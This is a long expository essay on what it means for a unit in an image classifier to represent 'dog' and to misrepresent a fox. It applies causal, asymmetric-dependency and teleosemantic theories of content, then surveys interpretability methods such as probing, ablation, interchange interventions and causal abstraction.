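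But a state usually correlates with several things at once. In Buckner's example, a state that controls a bird's feeding might correlate to differing degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, each of which predicts the reward to some extent. Stich similarly doubts that indication and function together can yield content as specific as Dretske needs. For unit D, the competing interpretations include "dog", "furry animal with a pointed muzzle" and "animal on a lawn". A defender of Dretske can answer that these correlations did not all contribute equally to recruiting the unit. To find out how much each contributed, the engineer would have to examine the training photographs and, if possible, copies of the network saved during training. The 10,000 test photographs cannot show this, because the network never learned from them.

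### Fodor: which connection depends on the other

Fodor wanted an answer that did not depend on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published his asymmetric dependency theory in 1987 and refined it in 1990. In this theory, errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way around. If a fox makes a person think "dog", the thought is still about dogs, since foxes cause it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too, but a person could learn to tell foxes from dogs and still think "dog" on seeing a dog.

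The engineer could try this on a network by first training the classifier further on foxes until unit D stopped firing for them, then checking whether it still fired for dogs. It probably would. Next, the engineer would have to remove the response to dogs and see whether the response to foxes also disappeared. There are many ways to remove the response to dogs, and the result may depend on which one the engineer uses. Cutting the unit's connections from earlier muzzle detectors would probably weaken both responses, so the fox response would seem to depend on the dog response. Retraining the network to keep unit D low for dogs and high for foxes might remove only the response to dogs, in which case the fox response would seem independent.

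Fodor could reply that his theory is about how the causal laws depend on one another, and that an engineer's edits are only fallible evidence of this. That may be right, but in the human case we have some idea why the dependence holds, since a person who sees a fox and says "dog" was trying to pick out dogs. It isn't clear what would make the dependence hold for unit D.

By Fodor's test, unit D might also represent the look of a dog rather than the animal. Dogs raise the unit's value only because they look a certain way in photographs, and a lifelike enough model of a dog would raise it too. Fodor's answer was that a concept of dogs isn't tied to any particular look, because an open-ended variety of evidence, such as a bark or a chewed shoe, can lead someone to think of a dog. This answer helps much less with unit D, which receives only pixels, through a fixed set of weights. Slater argues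 in *Naturalizing Semantics* that neither Fodor's proposal nor Dretske's succeeds.

### Teleosemantics: what training selected for

Teleosemantic theories start from the fact that things with functions can malfunction. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says these theories derive the norms of content from functional norms. A state misrepresents when it fails at a representational job. Functions are usually explained by natural selection. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in ancestors, while the thumping noise did nothing to preserve them.

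*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies this to neural networks. In Wentworth's example, a network's activation vector for horses sometimes becomes active for a cow at night. A researcher who looks only for correlations will conclude that the vector stands for a mixture of things, when it stands for horses and is sometimes wrong. If training optimised the vector to be active exactly when horses are present, that is its function, even if it sometimes fails. Researchers would therefore have to study the selection pressures in training as well as the finished network. Wentworth claims that this theory addresses misrepresentation, which correlational methods do not, but he does not claim that it is the right theory.

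Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of the system sets the standard for correctness, and this affects whether the state was wrong about the fox. Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer, the part that responds to the state. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call is true in the circumstances where the listeners' response would help them survive, so the calls mean "leopard" and "eagle". The consumer of unit D is the final step that turns activations into a label. Raising the score for "dog" lowers the training error when the training label is "dog", so on this view the unit's content is "dog" and its state was wrong about the fox.

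Karen Neander determines what a state represents by what it has the function of responding to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports her view that toads have perceptual states with the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. By analogy, unit D might represent "furry, with a pointed muzzle", and the error about the fox would then occur at a later stage.

Nicholas Shea's theory drops the requirement that functions come from evolution, so learning can supply them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that teleological requirements are broadly compatible with representation in AI systems. It is harder to say whether training gives a function to a single unit. One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue objected that a network could recognise everything perfectly even if each unit responded to a jumble of unrelated things, as long as there were enough units in the right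 arrangement.

The calculation that drives training shows how far this objection goes. Training lowers the loss *L* = −log *p*(correct label). Suppose that unit D, with activation *a*, feeds directly into the category scores with weights *w*_k. Then

∂*L*/∂*a* = Σ *w*_k (*p*_k − *y*_k)

where *y*_k is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. If the result is positive, the training step tends to lower *a* for that photograph. Take a fox to which the network currently gives *p*(dog) = 0.6 and *p*(fox) = 0.4, and suppose that a high value in unit D raises the dog score and lowers the fox score, with *w*_dog = 2 and *w*_fox = −1:

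2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (0.4 − 1) = 1.8

Training pushes the unit down for this fox. If it nevertheless fires for many foxes at the end, it is doing something that training worked against, and there is a good case for calling this an error. Now suppose that the unit raises both scores equally, with *w*_dog = *w*_fox = 2:

2 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.4 − 1) = 0

There is no pressure on the unit, because other units separate dogs from foxes. In that network, "dog or fox" would be the better description, even if the unit's responses were exactly the same. So selection acts on individual units, but what it selects for depends on how each one connects to the rest. To apply teleosemantics, an engineer needs the training labels and the unit's outgoing weights at several points during training. One calculation on the finished network isn't enough, because the weights changed during training and each step also adjusted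 the unit for other photographs.

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main complaint against teleosemantics is that functions are not determinate enough to yield determinate contents. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) traces a version of this complaint to Fodor. If two descriptions fit exactly the same things in a creature's past, selection for one was also selection for the other. The foxes in unit D's training set had a different label from the dogs, which separates "dog" from "dog or fox", but not from "animal with the look that all the training dogs and none of the foxes had".

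Bergman proposes accepting this result. Some representations may have indeterminate content, much as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If so, the engineer may be able to say that unit D was wrong about the fox, because "dog" and "animal with that look" both exclude this fox, without being able to say which of the two the unit represents. That seems reasonable for a single unit. Indeterminacy would be more troubling in a person's beliefs, but Bergman argues that it need not spread to them.

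Many philosophers reject teleosemantics for another reason, which *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecular duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate has no history of evolution or learning, so on these theories either its mental states have no content or it has no mental states, except perhaps conscious experiences. The paper tries to weaken the intuition that this is absurd. The equivalent for unit D would be a random number generator that happened to produce the classifier's exact weights. A teleosemanticist would have to say that this network's unit D cannot be wrong about foxes, though it behaves identically to the original. An ordinary copy of the classifier doesn't raise this problem, because its weights come from the original's training. The objection therefore matters more for whether the theory is true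 than for its use on real networks, which all have a training history. The practical difficulty for an engineer is that the developer may not have published that history.

### Predictions about what further observation would show

Another reader of the dialogue rejected the appeal to past selection and proposed deciding between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" by what the state leads the system to expect. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and their horse neurons become active. If this leads them to predict confidently that a flashlight would reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, they were wrong in a plain physical sense. If they thought brown fur and white-and-black spots were equally likely, the neurons may mean "horse or cow at night".

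Buckner develops a related idea, grounding content in the system's ability to detect and correct its own errors. Suppose an animal sees a plastic decoy and its duck representation becomes active. From past learning, it expects quacking and feathers. It finds neither, so it changes how much weight it gives to various cues. Over many such corrections, the representation tracks something more and more closely, and Buckner takes its content to be whatever further revision would make it track better. On this view, applying the duck representation to the decoy was an error because the revisions were making it respond less to decoys and more reliably to ducks.

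This may look circular, because it explains content by the correction of errors, and recognising an error seems to require already knowing the content. Buckner answers that the animal only has to notice that expected quacking is missing, and doesn't have to compare its state with the state's true content. The states that register quacking have simpler contents, which come from evolution or basic associative learning. This avoids the circle, but the account then needs a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's to explain the simpler contents. Buckner also argues that not every change the system makes counts as correct, since a bad change produces further prediction errors and tends not to last.

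A finished classifier makes no predictions about what another angle or a closer look would show. It receives one photograph, outputs a label, and leaves its weights unchanged. Buckner says that frogs that keep snapping at pellets, and never learn to tell them from flies, lack the kind of content his theory describes. By this standard, unit D in a finished classifier lacks it too, so there was no error about the fox for the theory to explain. The unit may still represent something, since Buckner allows that frogs may have simpler contents. The classifier is also not set up to check whether its outputs are right, though a supporter of the flashlight test might count "the label will be 'dog'" as a prediction.

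The account applies more easily to other vision models. Wentworth mentions a denoising network, which receives a degraded picture and restores it. If such a network restores a dark picture of a cow as a horse, a researcher can compare the result with the clean original. For such a model, the engineer should find out what a state contributes to the missing parts of the picture and whether training continues after mistakes. If unit D belonged to a denoising network and caused it to fill in a dog's tail behind the fox, the tail would be a specific false prediction. A tail halfway between a dog's and a fox's would be evidence that the unit represents "dog or fox".

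### Wrong by its own standard or by ours

Petersen explains that philosophers who want to explain representation in natural terms need a state that misrepresents "by its own lights", with no interpreter to supply the standard. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, however, we call this a mistake because we wanted it to pick out cats. Similarly, a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents something only through the people who read and write it. Petersen suspects that language models also fail to meet this requirement, because a model that writes that the earth is flat may be doing a good job of predicting the next word, which is what training rewarded.

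The classifier's case is somewhat different, because its training rewarded agreement with labels. People chose the categories and wrote the labels, but that doesn't settle whether the classifier now has the standard they set. Breeders chose the traits of sheepdogs for their own purposes, yet it is a fact about the dogs that selection shaped them to herd. If training lowered unit D's activation for foxes, that too is a fact about the network's history, and it would remain one even if everybody forgot what the labels meant.

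The two standards can differ when the training labels are mistaken. Suppose the people who labelled the training photographs had called every fox a dog. Training would then have favoured unit D's firing for foxes, and calling that firing an error would express our standard alone. Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) treats a similar consequence as a serious fault in theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's, which assign a state the content that it reliably tracked. It could turn out, for instance, that nothing in the world is really coloured and that our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way. These theories cannot easily allow for that possibility, which seems worth preserving for a person. There is less reason to insist that unit D represented dogs all along and learned to be wrong about foxes.

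In a stricter sense, a system has "its own standard" only if it treats its mistakes as mistakes. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a larger system handles a network's wrong answer as an error, and this tends to lead to correction, the correct algorithm may serve as an ideal towards which the network is being pulled. The training procedure handles the classifier's wrong answers this way, but after training nothing does unless the engineer collects the failures and trains it again. So a finished classifier can be wrong by a standard that training gave it, and not merely because we say so, but it doesn't apply that standard to itself.

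Some researchers have tried to determine what a network's states represent from the trained network alone. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to work out which unit stood for which digit. The method compared the angles between the units' weights with an average from five other networks whose labels were known. It identified the digits perfectly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but only 38 per cent of the time in networks trained without it, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A unit's relations to other units can therefore provide considerable evidence about what it stands for. However, the method still needs reference networks with known labels, and it does not show that any particular response is an error.

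### Dogs, fur or lawns

Labels can exclude foxes and still leave open what the unit represents. It might be the animal, the texture of its fur, or the lawn behind it. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly answered by shape, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered by texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that networks trained on a version of ImageNet with randomised textures relied more on shape and coped better with degraded images. Many people took the result to mean that an ordinary network's "dog" unit represents something closer to dog fur than to the animal.

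Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the texture in those pictures covered the background as well as the object, and included colours and pieces of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the complaint about backgrounds. Removing the conflicting texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training with randomised textures did, although the shapes in the pictures were unchanged.

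Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts, smoothed away texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The figures are the percentage of normal accuracy that remained:

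| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The conventionally trained ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. The shuffled pieces preserved texture, so they should have been enough if the network recognised objects mainly by texture. Better training reduced the weakness considerably, and CLIP came close to the human figures throughout. Not every newer network improved, and EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Reliance on these features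 also varied with the network's purpose. Models trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and models trained on medical images relied more on colour.

These results overturn the simple claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, if the claim is about what they need to recognise things. They don't show that texture is unimportant when cues conflict. Smoothing and shuffling weaken cues without removing them and may introduce artefacts, and the researchers selected most of the pictures because a ResNet50 had classified them very confidently. The comparison does not extend to the large vision-language models now in use.

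The table gives the accuracy of whole networks, so the engineer would have to repeat the test on unit D itself, recording its value for dogs with smoothed fur or shuffled parts. Even if that value depended heavily on fur, the unit might still represent dogs, because a system can detect one thing by means of another. A birdwatcher who identifies a species entirely by its song still recognises the bird. On Millikan's view, unit D could represent dogs by detecting their fur, because the label it helps to produce is correct only when there is a dog. On Neander's view, the same finding would be good evidence that the unit represents fur.

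For the lawn, the engineer should look at the training photographs. If they included plenty of dogs indoors and plenty of lawns with cows or picnickers, a unit that responded to grass would often have raised the wrong score, and training would have tended to weaken that response. If nearly every dog was on grass and almost nothing else was, little in the training made the unit's content "dog" rather than "lawn". If the engineer photographed a dog on a beach and unit D stayed low, calling that a miss would assume that the unit was supposed to detect dogs.

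## Showing that the model uses the state

Whatever unit D represents, its state helps explain why the classifier labelled the fox "dog" only if the later layers used that state. The engineer cannot tell whether they did from how often the unit fires, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

### Information that goes unused

The clearest demonstrations come from language models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to classify pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8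 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When the same design had been trained on an equally large sample of pairs not filtered by tense, the probe was right 82.9 per cent of the time.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that design fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, and was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. An engineer who adapts a pretrained image encoder to a new task should therefore expect to find information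 about dogs in it, even if the task has nothing to do with dogs.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what the model then does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, and removed the part of each state that lay along the probe's directions. For a single direction *w*, the altered state is

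*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy on the unaltered states was about 94 per cent.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
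|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depended on that information. A probe could also find where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. The random control matters most for grammatical relations. The 87-point fall there is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of each state's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 ruins most predictions.

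The finding about phrases applies to one layer and one way of running the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer might still recover the property.

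Neuroscientists face the same problem, usually without being able to edit the states they study. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, trained linear classifiers on brain scans of 15 people looking at pictures of objects. They asked other people to sort the same pictures as quickly as possible. If people's decisions draw on the pattern the classifier detects, they should be faster to sort pictures that lie far from the classifier's boundary. In one experiment, 11,745 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, contained decodable information about whether an object was animate. Distance from the boundary predicted people's speed for animate objects in 6,410. For the distinction between humans and animals, 4,863 voxels contained decodable information, but distance predicted speed in none.

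Grootswagers and colleagues state that such a correlation does not imply a causal link with behaviour, and *Decoding the Brain* treats agreement between a decoder and human performance as relatively weak evidence that the brain uses the information. The absence of a correlation is also weak evidence that the brain does not use it. No voxel predicted how quickly people sorted inanimate objects, although people did sort them.

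*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from networks that process images. Manipulating some units with an obvious interpretation changes the output, but how selectively a unit responds to a category poorly predicts how much the task depends on that unit. Unit D's precision of 0.86 therefore gives the engineer little reason to expect that the classifier relies on the unit.

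### Ablation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow a ladder of three kinds of question from the theory of causation. The questions are whether a state is correlated with an output, whether changing the state changes the output, and whether changing it would have altered the output for one particular input. Evidence that answers one question does not by itself answer the next. Probes and counts can answer only the first, so the engineer has to intervene to answer the other two.

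The simplest intervention is ablation. The engineer fixes unit D at zero, or at its average value over many photographs, and runs the classifier as usual. Suppose this reduces the share of dog photographs labelled "dog" from 92 to 51 per cent and lowers accuracy on the other categories by less than one percentage point. Suppose also that ablating randomly chosen units instead hardly changes the share of dog photographs labelled "dog". Then unit D contributes to the recognition of dogs in particular.

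The result does not show what the unit contributes. Ablating a detector for fur or muzzles might have a similar effect if most of the other animals in the collection were birds and fish. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then testing predictions that do not follow from competing accounts.

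An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because another unit may carry the same information. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a region of the mouse brain involved in planning movements. When they silenced it on one side, its activity quickly returned to normal afterwards. When they silenced it on both sides, its activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement, which suggests that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. An engineer who suspects that a second unit carries the same information as unit D can ablate both together. Some networks also compensate for damage. In language models, later parts partly make up for the loss of ablated ones, by an amount that varies with the input.

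Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing because the change disturbs circuits further along, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Setting unit D to zero in a classifier can have a similar effect if the unit is rarely at zero in normal operation, because the later layers then receive a value that training did not prepare them for.

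### Swapping a value from another photograph

An interchange intervention sets the unit to a value recorded from another input instead of an arbitrary value. The engineer runs the classifier on a photograph of a dog (the source input) and records the value of unit D. The engineer then runs it on a photograph of a cat (the base input), stops at unit D's layer, replaces the unit's value with the recorded one, and runs the remaining layers. If the later layers use a high value in unit D as a signal that a dog is present, the label should change to "dog".

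Interpretability researchers make this prediction exact with the notion of causal abstraction. They start from a hypothesis about what the network does, written as a simple algorithm. Here the algorithm has one variable, *Z*, which is 1 if the picture shows a dog and 0 otherwise, and it outputs "dog" when *Z* is 1 and "not dog" when *Z* is 0. An algorithm *H* is a causal abstraction of a network *L* if there is a translation *τ* from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a matching translation *ω* between interventions, such that for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

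*τ*(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under *ω*(*i*))

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. For unit D, *τ* might translate a value above the threshold as *Z* = 1 and a lower value as *Z* = 0. It might also translate every label other than "dog" as "not dog".

Real networks seldom satisfy this perfectly, so researchers measure how nearly they do. Take *N* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

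IIA = (1/*N*) Σ [ output(*b*; D ← D(*s*)) = algorithm(*b*; *Z* ← *Z*(*s*)) ]

The bracket counts 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. The engineer also needs to know how often swapping something irrelevant would give the predicted result. For a random direction *u* of length 1 in unit D's layer, the swap replaces the base's component along *u* with the source's:

*h*′ = *h*_b + (*u*·*h*_s − *u*·*h*_b) *u*

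If *u* points along unit D's own axis, this reduces to copying unit D's value. Suppose that the engineer tries 800 pairs of photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and repeats the swaps with 20 random directions. These invented figures show how many pairs came out as predicted, with the last column averaged over the random directions:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Unit D | Random direction |
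|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cats | dogs | "dog" | 130 | 4 |
| 200 dogs | cats | not "dog" | 90 | 6 |
| 200 cats | other cats | not "dog" | 198 | 199 |
| 200 dogs | other dogs | "dog" | 196 | 198 |

Unit D's IIA is 614/800, or 0.77, and the random directions average 407/800, or 0.51. An intervention that did nothing would score 0.50, because the algorithm predicts no change in half of the pairs. On the pairs where the output should change, unit D scores 0.55 and the random directions score 0.03. A reader needs both the mix of pairs and the baseline to judge whether an IIA of 0.77 is impressive.

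The baseline is a little too easy to beat, because the states for dogs and cats usually differ less along a random direction than along unit D. In a stricter control, the engineer would move each state as far along the random direction as the swap moved it along unit D.

Unit D was well ahead of this baseline too, so the engineer could conclude that the classifier uses the unit, though not that it relies on the unit alone. A high value was enough to change the label of most cat photographs to "dog". Some failures are to be expected, because the unit stays low for about one dog photograph in ten, and those photographs supplied low values. When the engineer put cat values into the 200 dog photographs, 110 kept their label, so other units must also support "dog". The result also depends on the measure, since a count of labels would treat a swap as a failure if it raised *p*(dog) from 0.02 to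 0.45 without making "dog" the top category. Hu and colleagues note that results of this kind can vary with the metric and with how the researcher alters the state.

Suppose unit D was low when the model correctly labelled a photograph of another fox. The engineer reruns the misclassified fox photograph with unit D set to that low value. If the label changes to "fox", the original high value made the difference in this case, and that finding belongs on the top rung of the ladder. Joshi and colleagues caution that such a finding doesn't extend to other inputs without a model of how the network works.

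### Steering

Steering pushes a state in a chosen direction without taking a value from another input. The engineer adds a multiple of a direction *v*,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

and observes the output as *α* grows. With a vision-language model, the engineer might steer the image encoder towards "dog" and count how many captions begin to mention one. The engineer should also check whether the captions still get the other objects right, since a push that makes the model write about dogs while forgetting the rest of the picture may simply have damaged the state.

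A direction that works well for a probe may not work for steering. Joshi and colleagues cite language models in which a linear probe was highly accurate, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. Successful steering also needs careful interpretation. Suppose *v* is unit D's own axis, and changing the model's output for a picture of an empty field to "dog" takes ten times the unit's highest natural value. This shows that the later layers respond to an extreme value, but not whether they respond to the values that photographs produce.

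The main advantage of interchange interventions, as Geiger and colleagues point out, is that they use only values that real inputs produce. The advantage is partial, because perhaps no photograph produces a dog's value in unit D together with a cat's values everywhere else. The engineer could check whether the altered states lie unusually far from natural ones, and give more weight to swaps between similar photographs, such as one of a dog and one of a cat on the same sofa.

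### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues combine these causal tests with an account of representation. By their criteria, a vehicle represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the vehicle could misrepresent the property. They illustrate the account with a task from research on children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" if they match in only one, as with two matching shapes and two different faces.

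A simple circuit solves the task with gates called XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs agree:

*B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)
*B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄)
*C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂)

Geiger and colleagues also built a small neural network by hand to do the same job. Its first hidden layer has four units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

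Write *p* for *h*₁ + *h*₂, the size of the difference within the first pair, and *q* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, the difference within the second. The remaining layers compute

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and the answer is "yes" when *y* is 0. No unit has the label *B*₂, but *h*₃ and *h*₄ together play its part. They are equal, both being 0, exactly when the second pair matches.

Suppose the first pair is 1 and 0 and the second pair is 1 and 1. Then *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network correctly answers "no". We then replace the values of *h*₃ and *h*₄ with those from a run where the second pair was 1 and 0. The new values are 1 and 0, so *q* becomes 1 and *y* = max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0. The network now answers "yes", as the circuit predicts when *B*₂ changes to 0. This swap also illustrates misrepresentation. The second pair still matches, but *h*₃ and *h*₄ are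 in the state that goes with a mismatch, which makes the answer wrong.

All three criteria are easy to apply here because Geiger and colleagues take the contents of the inputs and outputs as given and the circuit fits the network perfectly. For unit D, the counts support the information criterion and the swaps support the use criterion. Whether D can be in error still depends on the reasons for preferring "dog" to "dog or fox", since an algorithm with a variable for "dog or fox" might predict the swaps just as well.

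When Geiger and other colleagues examined a network that had learned this task from examples, they found no sets of units that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂. After rotating the layer's activation space, they found a few directions that corresponded to each variable. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps along the new axes give the outputs that the circuit predicts. If *φ* is the rotation, an interchange intervention rotates the base's state to *φ*(*h*_b), replaces some of its coordinates with those of *φ*(*h*_s), and rotates the result back.

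### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Searching for a direction carries a risk that swapping a single unit does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists "interpretability illusions" among the known problems and credits the warning to Makelov and colleagues.

A case with two units shows how a swap can mislead. Suppose unit E is 2 for dogs and 0 for cats but has no effect on any later layer, and unit F strongly raises the dog score but is 0 for every photograph. The network therefore uses neither of them to tell dogs from cats. Now let the search settle on the direction halfway between them, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. A dog's state is (2, 0), with a component of √2 along *v*, and a cat's state is (0, 0). Swapping the dog's component into the cat gives

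(0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

Unit F rises from 0 to 1, which raises the dog score and may change the label to "dog". The swap has combined information the network ignores with a pathway that no photograph activates, making the direction appear to carry the information that the network uses. In this example, the engineer can detect the problem by swapping both units completely, because the cat's state then becomes (2, 0) and the output doesn't change.

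Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and colleagues have published counterarguments to some recent critiques of causal methods. Real networks rarely contain a unit that has no effect or one that never varies, so the question is usually how much of a swap's effect comes from such combinations. Researchers who report a direction can test this by swapping its parts separately and together and comparing how much the output changes.

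### When any mapping is allowed

Rotation is only one way of redrawing a layer's space. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers may use any mapping that can be reversed, however contorted. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, for the kind of swaps that researchers make in practice:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as digital images can.
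2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If no two inputs share a state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the state, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it can map the result back to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the mapping performs the algorithm's computation.

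Their experiments suggest that this can also happen in practice. They repeated the comparison of two pairs, using reversible neural networks as mappings. In a small network with random weights, the best of five attempts reached an IIA above 80 per cent. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They could align an algorithm for this task with models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. The untrained models reached an IIA of 100 per cent, and the small ones aligned better before training than after.

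The choice of mapping also affects where a variable seems to be. With rotations, IIA for the comparison of pairs fell sharply in the third layer of the trained network, as if the intermediate results were gone, but it was close to perfect in every layer with the more powerful mappings. So an engineer who concludes that "dog" appears in layer 8 may be reporting what the chosen mapping can extract. Hu and colleagues advise treating the level of description as a hypothesis and testing the neighbouring levels, for example by checking whether the computation survives in the rest of the layer without the unit.

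Many researchers allow only rotations as mappings, and the proof does not apply under that restriction. Sutter and colleagues object that the restriction assumes networks encode information along straight directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

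Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on extreme overfitting. It proves that a perfect mapping exists, but leaves open whether anyone could learn it from limited data or whether it would work on new inputs. The experiments, however, measured IIA on examples that the mappings had not been trained on, and random networks still did well. Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that Sutter and colleagues struggled to learn the required mappings, but that difficulty arose with one algorithm, which copies its first input and scored about 50 per cent. For the other algorithms tested on the same network, the mappings worked in every layer.

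Geiger and colleagues' main reply is to accept the theorem and deny that it makes the notion useless. Even a contorted mapping tells a researcher how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, so they count the network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense. They illustrate this with another circuit for the pairs task:

*K*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)
*K*₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs
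*C* = *K*₂

Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair on its own, and *K*₁ has no effect on the answer. But XNOR(*K*₁, *K*₂) always equals *B*₂, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the original. To make the circuit behave as though the first pair matched, a researcher would have to replace the whole rule for *K*₂ with one that compares only *A*₃ and *A*₄. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this circuit an implementation of the original, but they accept that it may explain little about how the system solves the task.

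On their view, such a claim is explanatory because it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows in place of faces. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables, located with linear mappings, helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. This standard is reasonable, and it favours mappings that match how the system itself works. It also makes the strength of the claim a matter of degree, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Their own results offer some guidance, though. As the largest Pythia model they tested learned the task, simpler and simpler mappings became sufficient, and a linear one came close to perfect only when training was complete.

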